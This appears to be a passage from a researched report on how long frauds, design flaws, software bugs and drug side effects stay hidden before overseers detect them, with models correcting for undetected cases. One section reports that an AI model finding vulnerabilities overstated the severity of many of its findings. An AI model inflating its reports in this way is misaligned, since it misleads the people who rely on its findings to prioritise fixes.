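| Boeing tests an MCAS failure in the simulator, November 2012 | 3 years 1 month | 2 years 11 months | 6 years |
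| Boeing makes MCAS more powerful, March 2016 | Under 3 months | 2 years 5 months | 2 years 7 months |
| The FAA certifies the plane, March 2017 | None | 1 year 8 months | 1 year 8 months |

The first row counts from the December 2015 question, as the first specific warning, and the second from the June 2016 concerns. The last row counts from a date when Boeing already had both warnings. The six-year figure may be too long, because a system still under development can change before anyone flies on it. But by December 2015 at the latest, the single-sensor weakness was specific enough for somebody to ask about it.

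### Between the crashes

The flaw was known after 7 November 2018, but the planes kept flying. The FAA had deleted a reference to MCAS from a draft of its directive, so pilots learned about the danger but not the name of the system behind it. Boeing described MCAS to its airline customers on 10 November, after some had asked.

In December the FAA estimated that if nobody fixed MCAS, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the MAX fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. The agency still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on new software.

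The estimate covered decades of flying, so the risk over the next few months could have looked small. If the fleet flew for 30 years and the crashes were spread evenly, there would be one every two years, or roughly a one-in-five chance of a crash during a six-month wait for a fix. The chance that winter should have been lower, because Boeing had not yet built most of the planes. But even a few per cent would have been extraordinarily high for modern aviation. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018.

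The FAA said repeatedly that it lacked the data to justify grounding the MAX. Its head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure in December 2019 that he was not familiar with the details of the risk estimate. In the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), its chairman, Peter DeFazio, said that Boeing and the FAA had both "gambled with public safety" in these months.

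In January 2019 Boeing was still trying to limit pilot training on MCAS. It told the FAA that its reasons for leaving the system out of the training manual remained valid, and proposed that pilots only be required to read printed material about it. On 1 March the FAA replied that reading might not be enough.

Nine days later a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 just after takeoff from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed within about six minutes, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union, Canada and others grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March, four months after its emergency directive.

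## How long do frauds usually last before they are found?

In large samples, the typical fraud against an employer lasted about one year, false accounting at American public companies about two, and Ponzi schemes about three. Researchers measured duration differently in each sample, and none of the samples includes undetected frauds. Enron and Madoff are a poor guide to how long a fraud usually lasts, because people remember them partly for being extreme.

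### Frauds against employers

In ACFE's 2026 survey of 2,402 cases, the largest recent sample, the median fraud lasted 12 months before it was detected. The median was 18 months in the 2016 edition, fell to 12 by 2022 and has stayed there. Employers may be catching fraud sooner, or the investigators who answer the survey may be submitting a different mix of cases.

| How long the fraud lasted | Share of cases | Running total | Median loss |
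|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 33% | 33% | $40,000 |
| 7–12 months | 23% | 56% | $100,000 |
| 13–18 months | 9% | 65% | $150,000 |
| 19–24 months | 13% | 78% | $168,000 |
| 25–36 months | 9% | 87% | $250,000 |
| 37–48 months | 4% | 91% | $429,000 |
| 49–60 months | 4% | 95% | $800,000 |
| Over 60 months | 5% | 100% | $1,115,000 |

(The bump at 19 to 24 months probably comes from investigators rounding their estimates to two years.)

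The share of surviving frauds that ended each year fell through the fourth year. About 56% of all the frauds ended in the first year, half of the remainder ended in the second, about 41% of those still running ended in the third, and about 31% in the fourth. The rate rose again in the fifth year, but the later figures are rough because ACFE rounds its percentages. One likely reason for the earlier decline is that employers catch the clumsy frauds first, which leaves the better-hidden ones.

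Longer frauds also cost more, but the table doesn't show how much an employer would save by catching a particular fraud sooner, because the people who committed five-year frauds tended to be different from those who committed six-month ones. Frauds by ordinary employees lasted a median of 8 months and cost $50,000. Those by managers lasted 14 months and cost $125,000, and those by owners and executives lasted 23 months and cost $475,000. An executive's fraud therefore lasted about three times as long as an employee's and took about three times as much money each month, so the total loss was more than nine times as large.

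The median duration was 12 months whether one person, two people or a larger group committed the fraud. Accomplices can defeat a check that relies on two people, such as a second signature on a cheque, but each accomplice is another person who might reveal the fraud. Perhaps these effects cancel out.

### How cases get into the survey

ACFE asked fraud examiners it had certified to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the examiner had to be reasonably sure who had committed the fraud.

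Asking for the largest case probably makes frauds seem to last longer than they usually do. Of the examiners who responded, 29% had investigated more than 20 cases in the previous two years. If one of them had investigated 20 laptop thefts and a bookkeeper who wrote cheques to herself for four years, the survey would include only the bookkeeper's fraud. The other two conditions may have the opposite effect, since an old, well-hidden fraud can take longer to investigate and it may be harder to establish who was responsible.

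Most of these frauds involved things an employer could check without special expertise, such as whether the office chairs on a bill had been delivered. In 90% of the cases, somebody had stolen or misused the employer's assets, often by taking equipment or stock or by submitting false bills. Only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements, and these lasted a median of 24 months, twice the median for the whole survey.

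That difference doesn't show that opacity doubles the time a fraud lasts, because the longer duration could come from the fraudster's power over colleagues and records rather than from the difficulty of accounting. Senior people usually have the most control over a company's financial statements, and frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months overall.

Simple frauds can also last a long time. Fraud involving false expense claims lasted a median of 18 months, longer than payroll fraud (13 months) or theft of cash on the premises (9 months), even though almost any manager can understand a restaurant receipt. Expense fraud cost employers only about $1,900 a month, which may be too little to prompt anyone to look.

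### False accounts at public companies

*Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) uses a sample closer to Enron. The study was for COSO, a joint body of five American accounting and finance associations. The researchers read 1,759 SEC enforcement releases from 1998 to 2007 and identified 347 public companies that the SEC had accused of accounting fraud. They excluded honest mistakes and aggressive accounting that did not break the antifraud laws.

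The median fraud covered 24 months of accounts. The mean was 31.4 months, because a few very long frauds pulled it up. The longest lasted 15 years. Only 44 companies, or 13%, had issued false accounts for less than a year. In an earlier COSO study of cases from 1987 to 1997, the median was 21 months and the mean was 23.7.

Beasley and colleagues counted from the start of the first false accounting period to the end of the last one, so their figures can differ from the time a fraud took to be discovered. Suppose a sales director invents orders in December 2003, does it again in 2004, and then stops. The company's annual accounts for both years are false, so the researchers would count 24 months. If the auditor finds the invented orders in November 2005, the fraud has gone undetected for 23 months. If the auditor doesn't find them until November 2008, it has gone undetected for almost five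 years, but the researchers' count is still 24 months.

The result also depends on which cases the SEC pursued. It has limited staff, and may have preferred cases it expected to win or concentrated on particular industries. Most of the accused companies and people neither admitted nor denied the charges. The sample is also old. Only 61 of the companies issued false accounts for periods after 2002, when Congress tightened the rules on auditing and company accounts in response to scandals such as Enron. The figures therefore provide little evidence about whether the new rules shortened these frauds.

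These companies had expert overseers. Large audit firms audited 79% of them, and auditors gave almost all of them a clean opinion on the last set of false accounts. When the SEC named anyone, it named the chief executive, the chief financial officer or both in 89% of cases. A typical fraud in this sample therefore shared some of the features that made Enron's fraud difficult to uncover, including senior people who could mislead their auditor.

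Most of the methods were much simpler than Enron's. In 61% of cases, the company recorded revenue improperly. Some companies invented sales and hid the unsold goods from the auditors, while others kept the books open after the end of the year so that January's sales would count towards December. An auditor can recognise either trick but may not see the right warehouse or the real date on an invoice. Misstated inventory appeared in 51 cases and misstated investments in only 12. Enron's method of booking gains on hard-to-value investments was therefore unusual even among accounting frauds, although 18% of the companies disguised their fraud through deals with related parties.

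The 24-month median is therefore a questionable starting estimate of how long fraud would stay hidden in work that an overseer cannot understand. It mostly describes how long executives can keep telling fairly ordinary lies to people who would recognise the lies if they saw the evidence.

### Ponzi schemes

For Madoff, the closest comparison is the sample of Ponzi and pyramid schemes in *Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* by Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues (2015), who built it from court filings and press releases. They searched the SEC's website and found 376 separate cases from January 1988 to August 2012. For 367 of these, they could calculate the time from the scheme's alleged start to the SEC's first court filing, in which the SEC typically asks a judge to stop the scheme and freeze the money.

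The median scheme lasted 3.1 years, and the mean was 4.3 years. A quarter lasted 1.8 years or less, and a quarter lasted at least 5 years. These durations are closer to a true detection lag than the figure for false accounts, because they end when an overseer takes action. The start dates are less reliable because they are often the SEC's estimates, and the earliest records may be missing or forged, as with Madoff.

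The sample leaves out many schemes that people did discover. Deason and colleagues checked it against a legal handbook that lists 24 Ponzi cases and found that 11 were missing. In seven of those, the SEC had not used the term "Ponzi scheme" in the documents they examined. They could not find the other four on the SEC's website.

How long a Ponzi scheme lasts also depends on the economy. The SEC took more of them to court in 2008 and 2009 than at any other time in the sample, including 20 in the last quarter of 2009. Investors who lose money elsewhere want their savings back, as Madoff's did in 2008. A scheme that started in 2006 might therefore have ended after three years, and an identical one that started in 2003 after six, even if no regulator had been looking for them. The correlation between the number of schemes ending in a quarter and that quarter's return on the S&P 500 is fairly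 weak over the whole period, at −0.28.

Schemes tended to last longer if the operator targeted elderly people or had a personal connection with the victims, such as a shared religion. Schemes that advertised through newspapers, television or the internet were shorter. Deason and colleagues suggest this is because it is harder to build trust with strangers. Advertising may also bring a scheme to the attention of regulators.

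Few of these operators claimed to use anything as technical as Madoff's options strategy. About 13% said they invested in derivatives or other unusual financial instruments, compared with 20% who claimed to buy ordinary investments such as shares and bonds and 15% who described property development or mortgage lending. Most victims could have understood the business they thought they were investing in, but they had no way to check that it existed.

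### Cattle and car loans

A recent cattle Ponzi scheme shows how little expertise that check can require. The Texas company Agridime offered investors individual cattle for $2,000 each and promised to raise and sell them. According to FOX 4's *Federal jury convicts two brothers in $240 million Fort Worth cattle Ponzi*, it sold about 60,000 more cattle than it had. Anyone with access to the herd and the sales records could have compared the two numbers. Agridime took money from investors from January 2021 to December 2023. That period of about three years is close to the median for a Ponzi scheme, although Agridime raised about 16 times as much money as the median scheme.

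The alleged fraud at Tricolor, which lent money to car buyers with poor credit, would have been harder for an outsider to check. The company borrowed against those loans, promising its lenders the car buyers' payments if it failed to repay. The SEC has accused Tricolor of pledging the same car loans to several lenders and bond deals at once (Pape, 2026, *SEC sues three ex-Tricolor executives over bond fraud*). Investors in the bonds are owed about $945 million.

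If Tricolor lends a customer $15,000 for a used pickup truck and pledges that loan to two banks, each bank can check that the customer exists, has the truck and pays every month. These checks all pass, so each bank believes it has $15,000 of security, but there is only one loan between them. Somebody has to compare the two banks' lists of loans to discover the double pledge. The banks' staff know enough to do this, but each bank normally sees only its own list.

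Fraud allegations began to surface in August 2025, and on 10 September Tricolor filed for liquidation with $1 billion of debt, according to National Law Review's *Federal Judge Grants Evidentiary Hearing on Motion to Suppress in Tricolor* (2026). Three former executives have pleaded guilty and are cooperating with prosecutors, who say the founder, Daniel Chu, directed the double pledging. Chu is fighting the charges, and after a three-day hearing in October 2026 his lawyer asked the judge to exclude all the evidence investigators had taken from his electronic devices, according to National Law Review's *Federal Investigators Face Scrutiny Over Electronic Evidence Search in Tricolor Criminal Case*.

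Prosecutors have called the scheme "yearslong", according to Law360's *Tricolor's Ex-COO Cops To Fraud Charges Tied To Collapse*. That is too vague to compare with the medians, but it suggests that most of the delay came before August 2025. The company collapsed less than six weeks after the allegations became public.

### Where Enron and Madoff fall

| Class of fraud | Sample | Duration | What the figure measures |
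|---|---|---|---|
| Frauds against employers | 2,402 cases investigated in 2024–2025 (ACFE) | Median 12 months | Start to detection, as reported by the investigator |
| Frauds by owners and executives | Part of the same survey | Median 23 months | The same |
| False financial statements | 6% of the same survey | Median 24 months | The same |
| False accounts at US public companies | 347 companies in SEC releases, 1998–2007 (Beasley and colleagues) | Median 24 months, mean 31.4 months | Start of the first false accounting period to the end of the last |
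| Ponzi schemes | 367 cases that the SEC took to court, 1988–2012 (Deason and colleagues) | Median 3.1 years, mean 4.3 years | Alleged start to the SEC's first court filing |

Enron's false accounting lasted four years, which was long but not exceptional. That is about twice the median for false accounts in either sample, and about 91% of all the frauds in ACFE's survey had ended within four years. Two of Enron's individual devices were closer to the median. The Rhythms hedge lasted 2 years 4 months. The Raptors lasted about 18 months if counted to October 2001, when Enron announced the losses, or just under two years if counted to the Powers Report. The four-year figure comes from Chewco, which was also the easiest of the three to check.

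Even if Madoff's scheme began in 1992, as he claimed, it lasted about 16 years, more than five times the median for a Ponzi scheme. If it began in the 1970s, it lasted at least nine times the median. Lower promises are easier to keep, but the returns Madoff reported, which averaged 15.6% a year, were not especially low for a Ponzi scheme. Operators in the sample promised a median minimum return of 12% and a median maximum of 25%.

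The SEC's failures explain only part of the difference. If the SEC had shut Madoff down when Markopolos first wrote to it in May 2000, the scheme would still have lasted about eight years by Madoff's own account, longer than at least three-quarters of the schemes in the sample.

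## How long do design flaws and software bugs stay hidden?

People involved in the Madoff case disagreed by about 20 years on when his fraud began. Software bugs are usually easier to date, because programmers keep a record of every change to the code. Researchers using these records found that security bugs typically lasted one to four years, depending on the counting method. Some flaws in physical products have lasted much longer, including one in the Boeing 737's rudder controls that went unrecognised for almost 29 years.

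### Finding the day a bug began

Most of this research concerns vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could use to break into a system or disrupt it. It also concentrates on open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. Maintainers oversee these projects and decide which changes to accept. Each accepted change, called a commit, is dated, so researchers can measure a vulnerability's lifetime from the commit that introduced it to the commit that fixed it. This is slightly longer than the detection lag, because maintainers need time to write the fix.

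Researchers can often find the fixing commit from its label. To find the commit that introduced the bug, they look up the last edit before the fix to each line of code that the fix changed. Those edits may have different dates, and some may have been harmless. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that introducing a vulnerability took at least four commits on average, which means many vulnerabilities have no single starting date.

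Suppose developers released a program in January 2008 and fixed a bug in it in January 2020 by changing two lines. Somebody had last edited one of those lines in January 2012 and the other in January 2018. Three reasonable methods give very different lifetimes:

| Method | Counted from | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Most recent edit | January 2018 | 2 years |
| Average date of the edits | January 2015 | 5 years |
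| First version listed as affected, if the record says "all versions" | January 2008 | 12 years |

If the edit of 2012 introduced the bug, it really lasted eight years and all three methods are wrong.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues tested the first two methods on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins other people had already traced. Counting from the most recent edit underestimated lifetimes by 347 days on average, while using a weighted average of the dates overestimated them by 117 days. The estimate for a single bug could easily be wrong by two years or more, but the errors went in both directions and largely cancelled out in big samples.

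They then used the weighted average to estimate most of the lifetimes in a larger sample from 11 projects, including the Firefox browser and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The mean lifetime was 1,501 days (about four years) and the median was 1,078 days (just under three years).

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, reported in *Securing the world's software* (2021) that a vulnerability typically went undisclosed for 218 weeks, and that releasing a fix took another 4.4 weeks. Many of the records it used list a bug only as affecting some version "and before". GitHub counted all of those earlier versions as affected, and acknowledged that this probably made its estimate too long. In *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), Blessing, Specter and Weitzner checked records of this kind by hand and concluded that they were almost always wrong,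 so they avoided projects that relied on them. In the three libraries of encryption code they studied, the median time from the release of the first affected version to the release of the fix was 4.18 years.

GitHub's 218 weeks also equals 4.18 years, but the match is a coincidence. Both academic studies cover OpenSSL, an encryption library. Blessing and colleagues found a median of 4.1 years for it, while Alexopoulos and colleagues found 6.9. Much of this gap may be because OpenSSL's developers typically went two or three years between major versions, so new code could wait a long time before its release.

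Other estimates are shorter. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that half of vulnerabilities remained unfixed for more than a year, and an earlier study put the median at 438 days. Three years is a reasonable middle figure for large open-source projects before 2021.

### Do old bugs get harder to find?

Among software vulnerabilities that were eventually fixed, one that had already lasted five years was about as likely to be fixed in the next year as a new one. The chance was roughly 22% a year, based on figures from Alexopoulos and colleagues, who concluded that people find the vulnerabilities within a project in more or less random order. Frauds against employers, by contrast, became less likely to end with each of the first four years they survived.

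The type of mistake made no clear difference either. Some types seemed to last longer across the whole sample, but only because they were more common in projects where every type lasted longer. The project mattered a great deal. Vulnerabilities lasted about two years on average in Chromium, the browser Google Chrome is based on, and almost nine in Tcpdump, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Projects with older code tended to have older vulnerabilities.

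The average age of the vulnerabilities that developers fixed also rose by about 43 days each year. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that developers were adding vulnerabilities as fast as they removed them than that they were adding fewer and working through the old ones. The second explanation should have shifted the mix of ages towards old bugs, but the researchers found that the distribution had kept its shape while its average grew. GitHub's analysis is consistent with their conclusion, since it suggests that a line of code written in 2020 was as likely to introduce a vulnerability as one written in 2016.

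Even a developer fixing a vulnerability can miss part of it. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, collected 26 cases in which a fix for a Linux kernel security bug left part of the bug in place or introduced another. One developer corrected the same mistake in several file systems but overlooked it in one more. Another meant to clear two pieces of memory but, because of a typo, cleared the first one twice, and nobody noticed for 1,564 days.

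Developers caught most of the 26 faulty fixes within 50 to 200 days, much faster than the usual three years. One likely reason is that a published fix draws other experts to the same few lines. But Liu and colleagues, working by 2022, found these cases mainly by searching public records for words such as "incomplete", so they could collect only mistakes that somebody had already admitted. They then built a tool to look for similar mistakes and found two more.

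### Bugs that last five days

Continuous testing can find some bugs within days. Google's free OSS-Fuzz service tests open-source projects around the clock by feeding programs huge numbers of slightly altered inputs and watching for crashes and other errors, a method called fuzzing. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, analysed the 23,907 bugs the service reported in 316 projects between 2016 and 2020. The median time from a bug's introduction to its detection was five days.

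The medians of five days and three years can both be correct because the two samples contain different bugs. Only 98 of the OSS-Fuzz bugs were in the public list of vulnerabilities from which the other studies drew their cases. When a fuzzer finds a bug and the developers fix it before the next release, they have little reason to list it. The longer lifetimes therefore mostly describe bugs that quick checks had missed. Fuzzers also detect only certain kinds of failure, and may miss a bug that produces a wrong answer without crashing the program.

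Fuzzing had no visible effect on the lifetimes of listed Linux vulnerabilities. It became common around 2016, and Alexopoulos and colleagues expected it to shorten the lifetimes of memory errors, its usual target, compared with other bugs, but both groups kept following the same trend. One reason may be that each new kind of test creates conditions that earlier ones did not. In the kernel's code for USB devices, a researcher reported a batch of vulnerabilities in 2017 and another in 2019. A separate team then found more by simulating USB devices, even though others had already fuzzed those versions extensively.

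OSS-Fuzz found bugs much sooner when they appeared more often. It labels some bugs "fuzz blockers" because the fuzzer runs into them constantly, and it found these in a median of 0.6 days, compared with 3.3 days for other bugs of the same types. It found "flaky" bugs, which do not reliably appear even when the fuzzer repeats the same input, in a median of 34 days, compared with 4 days for the rest.

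### Old bugs and new AI models

All these lifetimes come from before 2026, when AI models began finding old vulnerabilities in large numbers. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected organisations because attackers might misuse it. Anthropic reported that many of the vulnerabilities the model found were ten or twenty years old. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* also mentions a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg.

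Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, shows how many of the findings people had confirmed:

| Stage, for open-source projects | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Claimed by the model, all levels of severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Found to be real and rated high or critical | 1,094 |

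Six outside security firms did most of the checking. They confirmed about nine in ten of the findings they reviewed, but the model had overstated the severity of many. Anthropic's report doesn't break the findings down by age, so it is unclear how long a typical flaw had gone undetected.

The older research could hardly have captured bugs as old as the one in OpenBSD. The current record of changes to the Linux kernel begins in 2005, and Alexopoulos and colleagues excluded vulnerabilities already present then from their hand-traced sample because they could not determine their age. The longest lifetimes in the sample were about 5,000 days, or 13 to 14 years, close to the maximum the records allowed.

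Maintainers had fixed few of the newly found bugs by late May. They had patched 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported to them. The company's public tally, quoted in Openwall (2026), listed 97 patches for 1,596 vulnerabilities of all severities in 281 projects. The security writer Bruce Schneier thought something about these figures was "fishy" and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details (Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026)).

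Anthropic gave some plausible reasons. Most of the reports were recent, some fixes may have gone uncounted, and serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. Volunteers maintain many of these projects, and some had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Firefox's developers, who had access to the model themselves, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version.

A few hours of computing may now be enough to end the warning lag for bugs like these. Maintainers still have to read each warning, decide whether it is right and write a fix, so more of the remaining delay is likely to be response lag.

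### Waiting for rare conditions

A person or an AI model that examines the code can find a bug before it causes trouble. Overseers who cannot do this have to wait for the flaw to appear, and if it appears only in rare conditions, even competent overseers can wait years.

Imagine an airliner with a valve that jams, at random, once in every 10 million flights. If *p* is the chance of a jam on one flight and *n* is the number of flights, the chance of seeing at least one jam is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With each plane making 2,000 flights a year:

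| Experience | Flights | Chance of at least one jam |
|---|---|---|
| A test programme | 2,000 | 0.02% |
| 100 planes for one year | 200,000 | 2% |
| 500 planes for one year | 1 million | 10% |
| 5,000 planes for one year | 10 million | 63% |

The manufacturer's tests would almost certainly miss the fault. The average wait for the first jam would be 50 years with a fleet of 100 planes but only one year with a fleet of 5,000. Flaws therefore appear sooner in a popular product, though more people are exposed to them. Investigators may need more than one jam to see a pattern, and if they need three, the average wait is three times as long.

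OSS-Fuzz fits this explanation well. It finds bugs quickly partly because it runs programs an enormous number of times in a few days, and it still takes longer to find bugs that rarely appear.

The calculation assumes that nobody can foresee the conditions or create them on purpose. Boeing's staff had asked about a failed sensor years before one activated MCAS on a passenger flight, so that flaw could have been found before an accident. Volkswagen deliberately exploited the gap between testing and use with software that limited emissions properly only under test conditions.

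If a flaw stays hidden mainly because it appears only under rare conditions, most of the delay should come before the first specific warning. Rarity is a much weaker excuse when the warning came early and the flaw was still recognized late, because overseers had something to act on. The Boeing 737's rudder and General Motors' ignition switch illustrate the two patterns.

### The rudder of the older 737s

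The rudder is the movable surface on the tail fin that swings a plane's nose left or right. On the 737s that the FAA first certified in December 1967, a single hydraulic unit moved the rudder, controlled by a valve about the size of a finger. The valve had one slide inside another so that if one jammed, the other could still work. In rare circumstances, however, the outer slide could jam in a position that made the rudder move opposite to the pilot's command.

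The 737 flew for 23 years before an accident that investigators later attributed to this fault. On 3 March 1991, United Airlines flight 585 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing all 25 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, could not at first determine the cause. In July 1992 a United pilot noticed a rudder problem on another 737 during a ground check, and tests showed that its valve could reverse the rudder. Investigators still could not establish that this had caused the crash.

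On 8 September 1994, USAir flight 427 crashed near Pittsburgh in a similar way, killing 132 people. In June 1996 the crew of an Eastwind Airlines 737 struggled with a rudder that moved without their command, but they landed safely and could describe what happened. That autumn, investigators pumped hot hydraulic fluid into a very cold valve, and the valve jammed. A Boeing engineer who studied the results realised that such a jam could reverse the rudder. In November the FAA ordered airlines to test the rudder units on their 737s, and it later required a redesigned valve.

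The NTSB concluded in 1999 that a reversal had most likely caused the USAir crash, and in 2001 it reached the same conclusion about the United crash. Boeing had accepted that the valve could reverse, but not that the evidence proved it had done so in the accidents. The investigation took so long partly because the valves showed no clear marks of a jam.

Most of this delay fits the rare-trigger explanation. The fleet made tens of millions of flights before anyone identified the fault, and the decisive test used temperatures far more extreme than those in normal operation. But the delay could have been shorter. Once the engineers knew what kind of jam to look for, they could produce one in a laboratory, and the test didn't require 1996 technology.

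### The General Motors ignition switch

In February 2002 General Motors engineer Raymond DeGiorgio approved an ignition switch for the company's new small cars even though it turned more easily than the specification allowed. A heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

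The ignition switch fault in GM's Chevrolet Cobalt did not stay hidden for long. By 2004 GM staff had switched off a moving Cobalt by bumping the key, and the company opened an internal inquiry, which it closed in 2005 without changing the switch. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that staff had classified the stalling as a customer convenience issue. They had not understood that turning the key also disabled the airbags, although others at GM had designed the airbags to work that way.

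The stalls were common enough to draw complaints, but a fatal crash also required the key to slip just before an impact. Each crash looked like an ordinary road accident. In November 2004, Candice Anderson's Saturn Ion left a road in Texas and hit a tree, killing her passenger. She pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide, and a judge cleared her ten years later, after GM had linked the crash to the switch.

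In February 2007 a Wisconsin state trooper investigating another fatal crash wrote a report that linked the switch to the airbags' failure to inflate. Both GM and the federal road-safety regulator had copies. The regulator considered opening an investigation into the Cobalt's airbags that year but decided against it.

In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so GM's investigators could not see why older cars had the problem and newer ones did not. In 2013 an engineer working for the family of a dead driver took apart switches from different years and found the change. GM began a recall in February 2014 that eventually covered about 2.6 million cars. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

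| | 737 rudder valve | GM ignition switch |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | December 1967 | February 2002 |
| First fatal accident later linked to it | March 1991 | November 2004 or earlier |
| First specific warning | July 1992 | February 2007 |
| Recognition | November 1996 | February 2014 |
| Warning lag | 24 years 7 months | 5 years |
| Response lag | 4 years 4 months | 7 years |
| Detection lag | 28 years 11 months | 12 years |

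Both warning dates are debatable. The 1992 valve fault arose slightly differently from the one in the later tests, and if it doesn't count as a warning, almost the whole delay for the rudder was warning lag. GM's 2004 inquiry identified the loose key but not its effect on the airbags. If that inquiry counts as the first warning, more than nine of GM's twelve years came after it. Whichever dates are used, rare conditions explain much more of the delay for the rudder than for the switch.

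### Medicines

Medicines offer many more examples of a similar problem. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has only a 26% chance of producing even one case. Regulators therefore expect to learn about some side effects after a drug goes on sale.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) reviewed drugs that companies or regulators withdrew between 1953 and 2013, most often because of liver damage. The median time from the first report of a harmful reaction to the first withdrawal was six years, and for a quarter of the drugs the gap was at least 15 years. The delays did not consistently shorten over the decades.

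The six years start with the first report, so they are closer to a response lag than to a full detection lag, which would also include the time from a drug's launch to that report. Somebody had already seen the problem in patients by then, so rarity alone cannot explain the delay that followed. Authorities also disagreed about what to do. They withdrew only 43 of the drugs worldwide, while 179 left the market in just one country. Some of these disagreements may have been reasonable, because a drug that occasionally damages the liver can still be worth taking for a serious disease.

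A first report is also weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. In 72% of cases, the evidence for withdrawal was anecdotal reports, such as a doctor's account of what happened to a patient. Suppose 100,000 people take the drug that causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and one of them would have had liver failure anyway. About 11 people will fall ill, but they will probably see 11 different doctors, each with a single case and several possible explanations for it. Nobody can see the pattern until someone puts the cases together.

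## How do undiscovered cases distort the averages?

Every duration in the last two sections comes from a problem that somebody discovered. The samples leave out any fraudster who stopped in time to avoid being caught and any flawed product that went out of use before it hurt someone. The averages could therefore be higher or lower than they would be for all frauds and flaws.

Suppose ten bookkeepers start stealing in the same month. Their employers catch five of them after a year. The other five steal for four years and retire undetected. A survey of detected frauds will report an average of one year, although the true average is two and a half. If the other five stop after two months instead, the survey will still report one year, but the true average is seven months. The survey doesn't show in either case that half the thieves escaped.

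Slow cases can also be missing because not enough time has passed for anyone to find them. Suppose two frauds begin every January, and one is always discovered after one year and the other after ten. In January 2026, a researcher collects all the known frauds that began in 2016 or later. She finds ten short ones and only one long one, so her average is 1.8 years instead of the true 5.5. This is less of a problem for ACFE's survey and the SEC's Ponzi cases, because those samples select cases by when they ended, however long ago they began. It matters a lot for anything new, since a program written in 2020 can't yet have a bug that went unnoticed for ten years.

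Famous cases have the opposite bias, making frauds seem to last longer than they do. If 90 of 100 frauds last one year and the other 10 last ten years, the average duration is 1.9 years. But if each fraud costs $1 million a year and its chance of becoming famous is proportional to its total cost, the average famous fraud lasts 5.7 years. The bias is probably worse for Ponzi schemes, because investors' supposed profits compound, so doubling a scheme's duration can more than double the losses.

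### Separating detection from quiet endings

A simple model can correct for some of the missing cases. Let *d* be the yearly rate at which cases still hidden are detected (the detection hazard), and *e* the yearly rate at which they end unnoticed. Suppose both rates are constant and the same for every case.

Hidden cases then disappear at a total rate of *d* + *e*, so the share still hidden after *t* years is exp(−(*d* + *e*)*t*). The average case lasts 1/(*d* + *e*) years. Whenever a case ends, the chance that it ends through detection is *d*/(*d* + *e*), whether it has lasted a month or ten years. Detected cases therefore last just as long, on average, as the ones that nobody notices:

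**average duration of detected cases = 1/(d + e)**

**detection likelihood = d/(d + e)**

The detection likelihood is the share of all cases that are ever detected. If detected frauds last two years on average and a third of all frauds are detected, the combined yearly rate of detection and undetected ending (*d* + *e*) is one half, and the rate of detection (*d*) is one sixth. If only detection ended frauds, they would last six years on average. The detected frauds averaged only two years because most of the frauds that would have taken longer to detect had already ended.

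| Years since onset | Share of the eventually detected cases that overseers have found | Share of all cases that overseers have found | The same share if no case ended unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 13% | 15% |
| 2 | 63% | 21% | 28% |
| 5 | 92% | 31% | 57% |
| 10 | 99% | 33% | 81% |

The last column is the better guide to a fraud that will continue until someone stops it. It shows overseers finding about 15% of such frauds within a year, compared with 39% when only detected frauds are counted.

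The correction requires the likelihood of detection, which cannot be estimated from durations alone. Detected frauds would also average two years if *d* were 0.5 and *e* were zero, so that every fraud came to light, or if *d* were 0.05 and *e* were 0.45, so that only one in ten did. Harrington and Wei (2017) make this point about price-fixing cartels in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?* and add that other researchers have often overlooked it.

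The likelihood that a fraud is never discovered probably varies by type. An employee who pads his expenses can stop before anyone notices, but the operator of a Ponzi scheme owes investors money he doesn't have, so few large Ponzi schemes can end without being discovered.

### When the rates differ

Real cases don't all have the same rates. Suppose there are 100 clumsy frauds and 100 careful ones, and both kinds end unnoticed at a rate of 0.2 a year. Overseers detect the clumsy frauds at a rate of 0.8 a year and the careful ones at 0.05. The clumsy frauds last one year on average, and overseers catch 80 of them. The careful ones last four years on average, and overseers catch 20. The detected frauds therefore last 1.6 years on average, compared with 2.5 for all 200.

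Half the frauds are detected, after an average of 1.6 years, so the simple model would estimate an average wait for detection of 3.2 years. That is far below the actual average of 20 years for the careful frauds.

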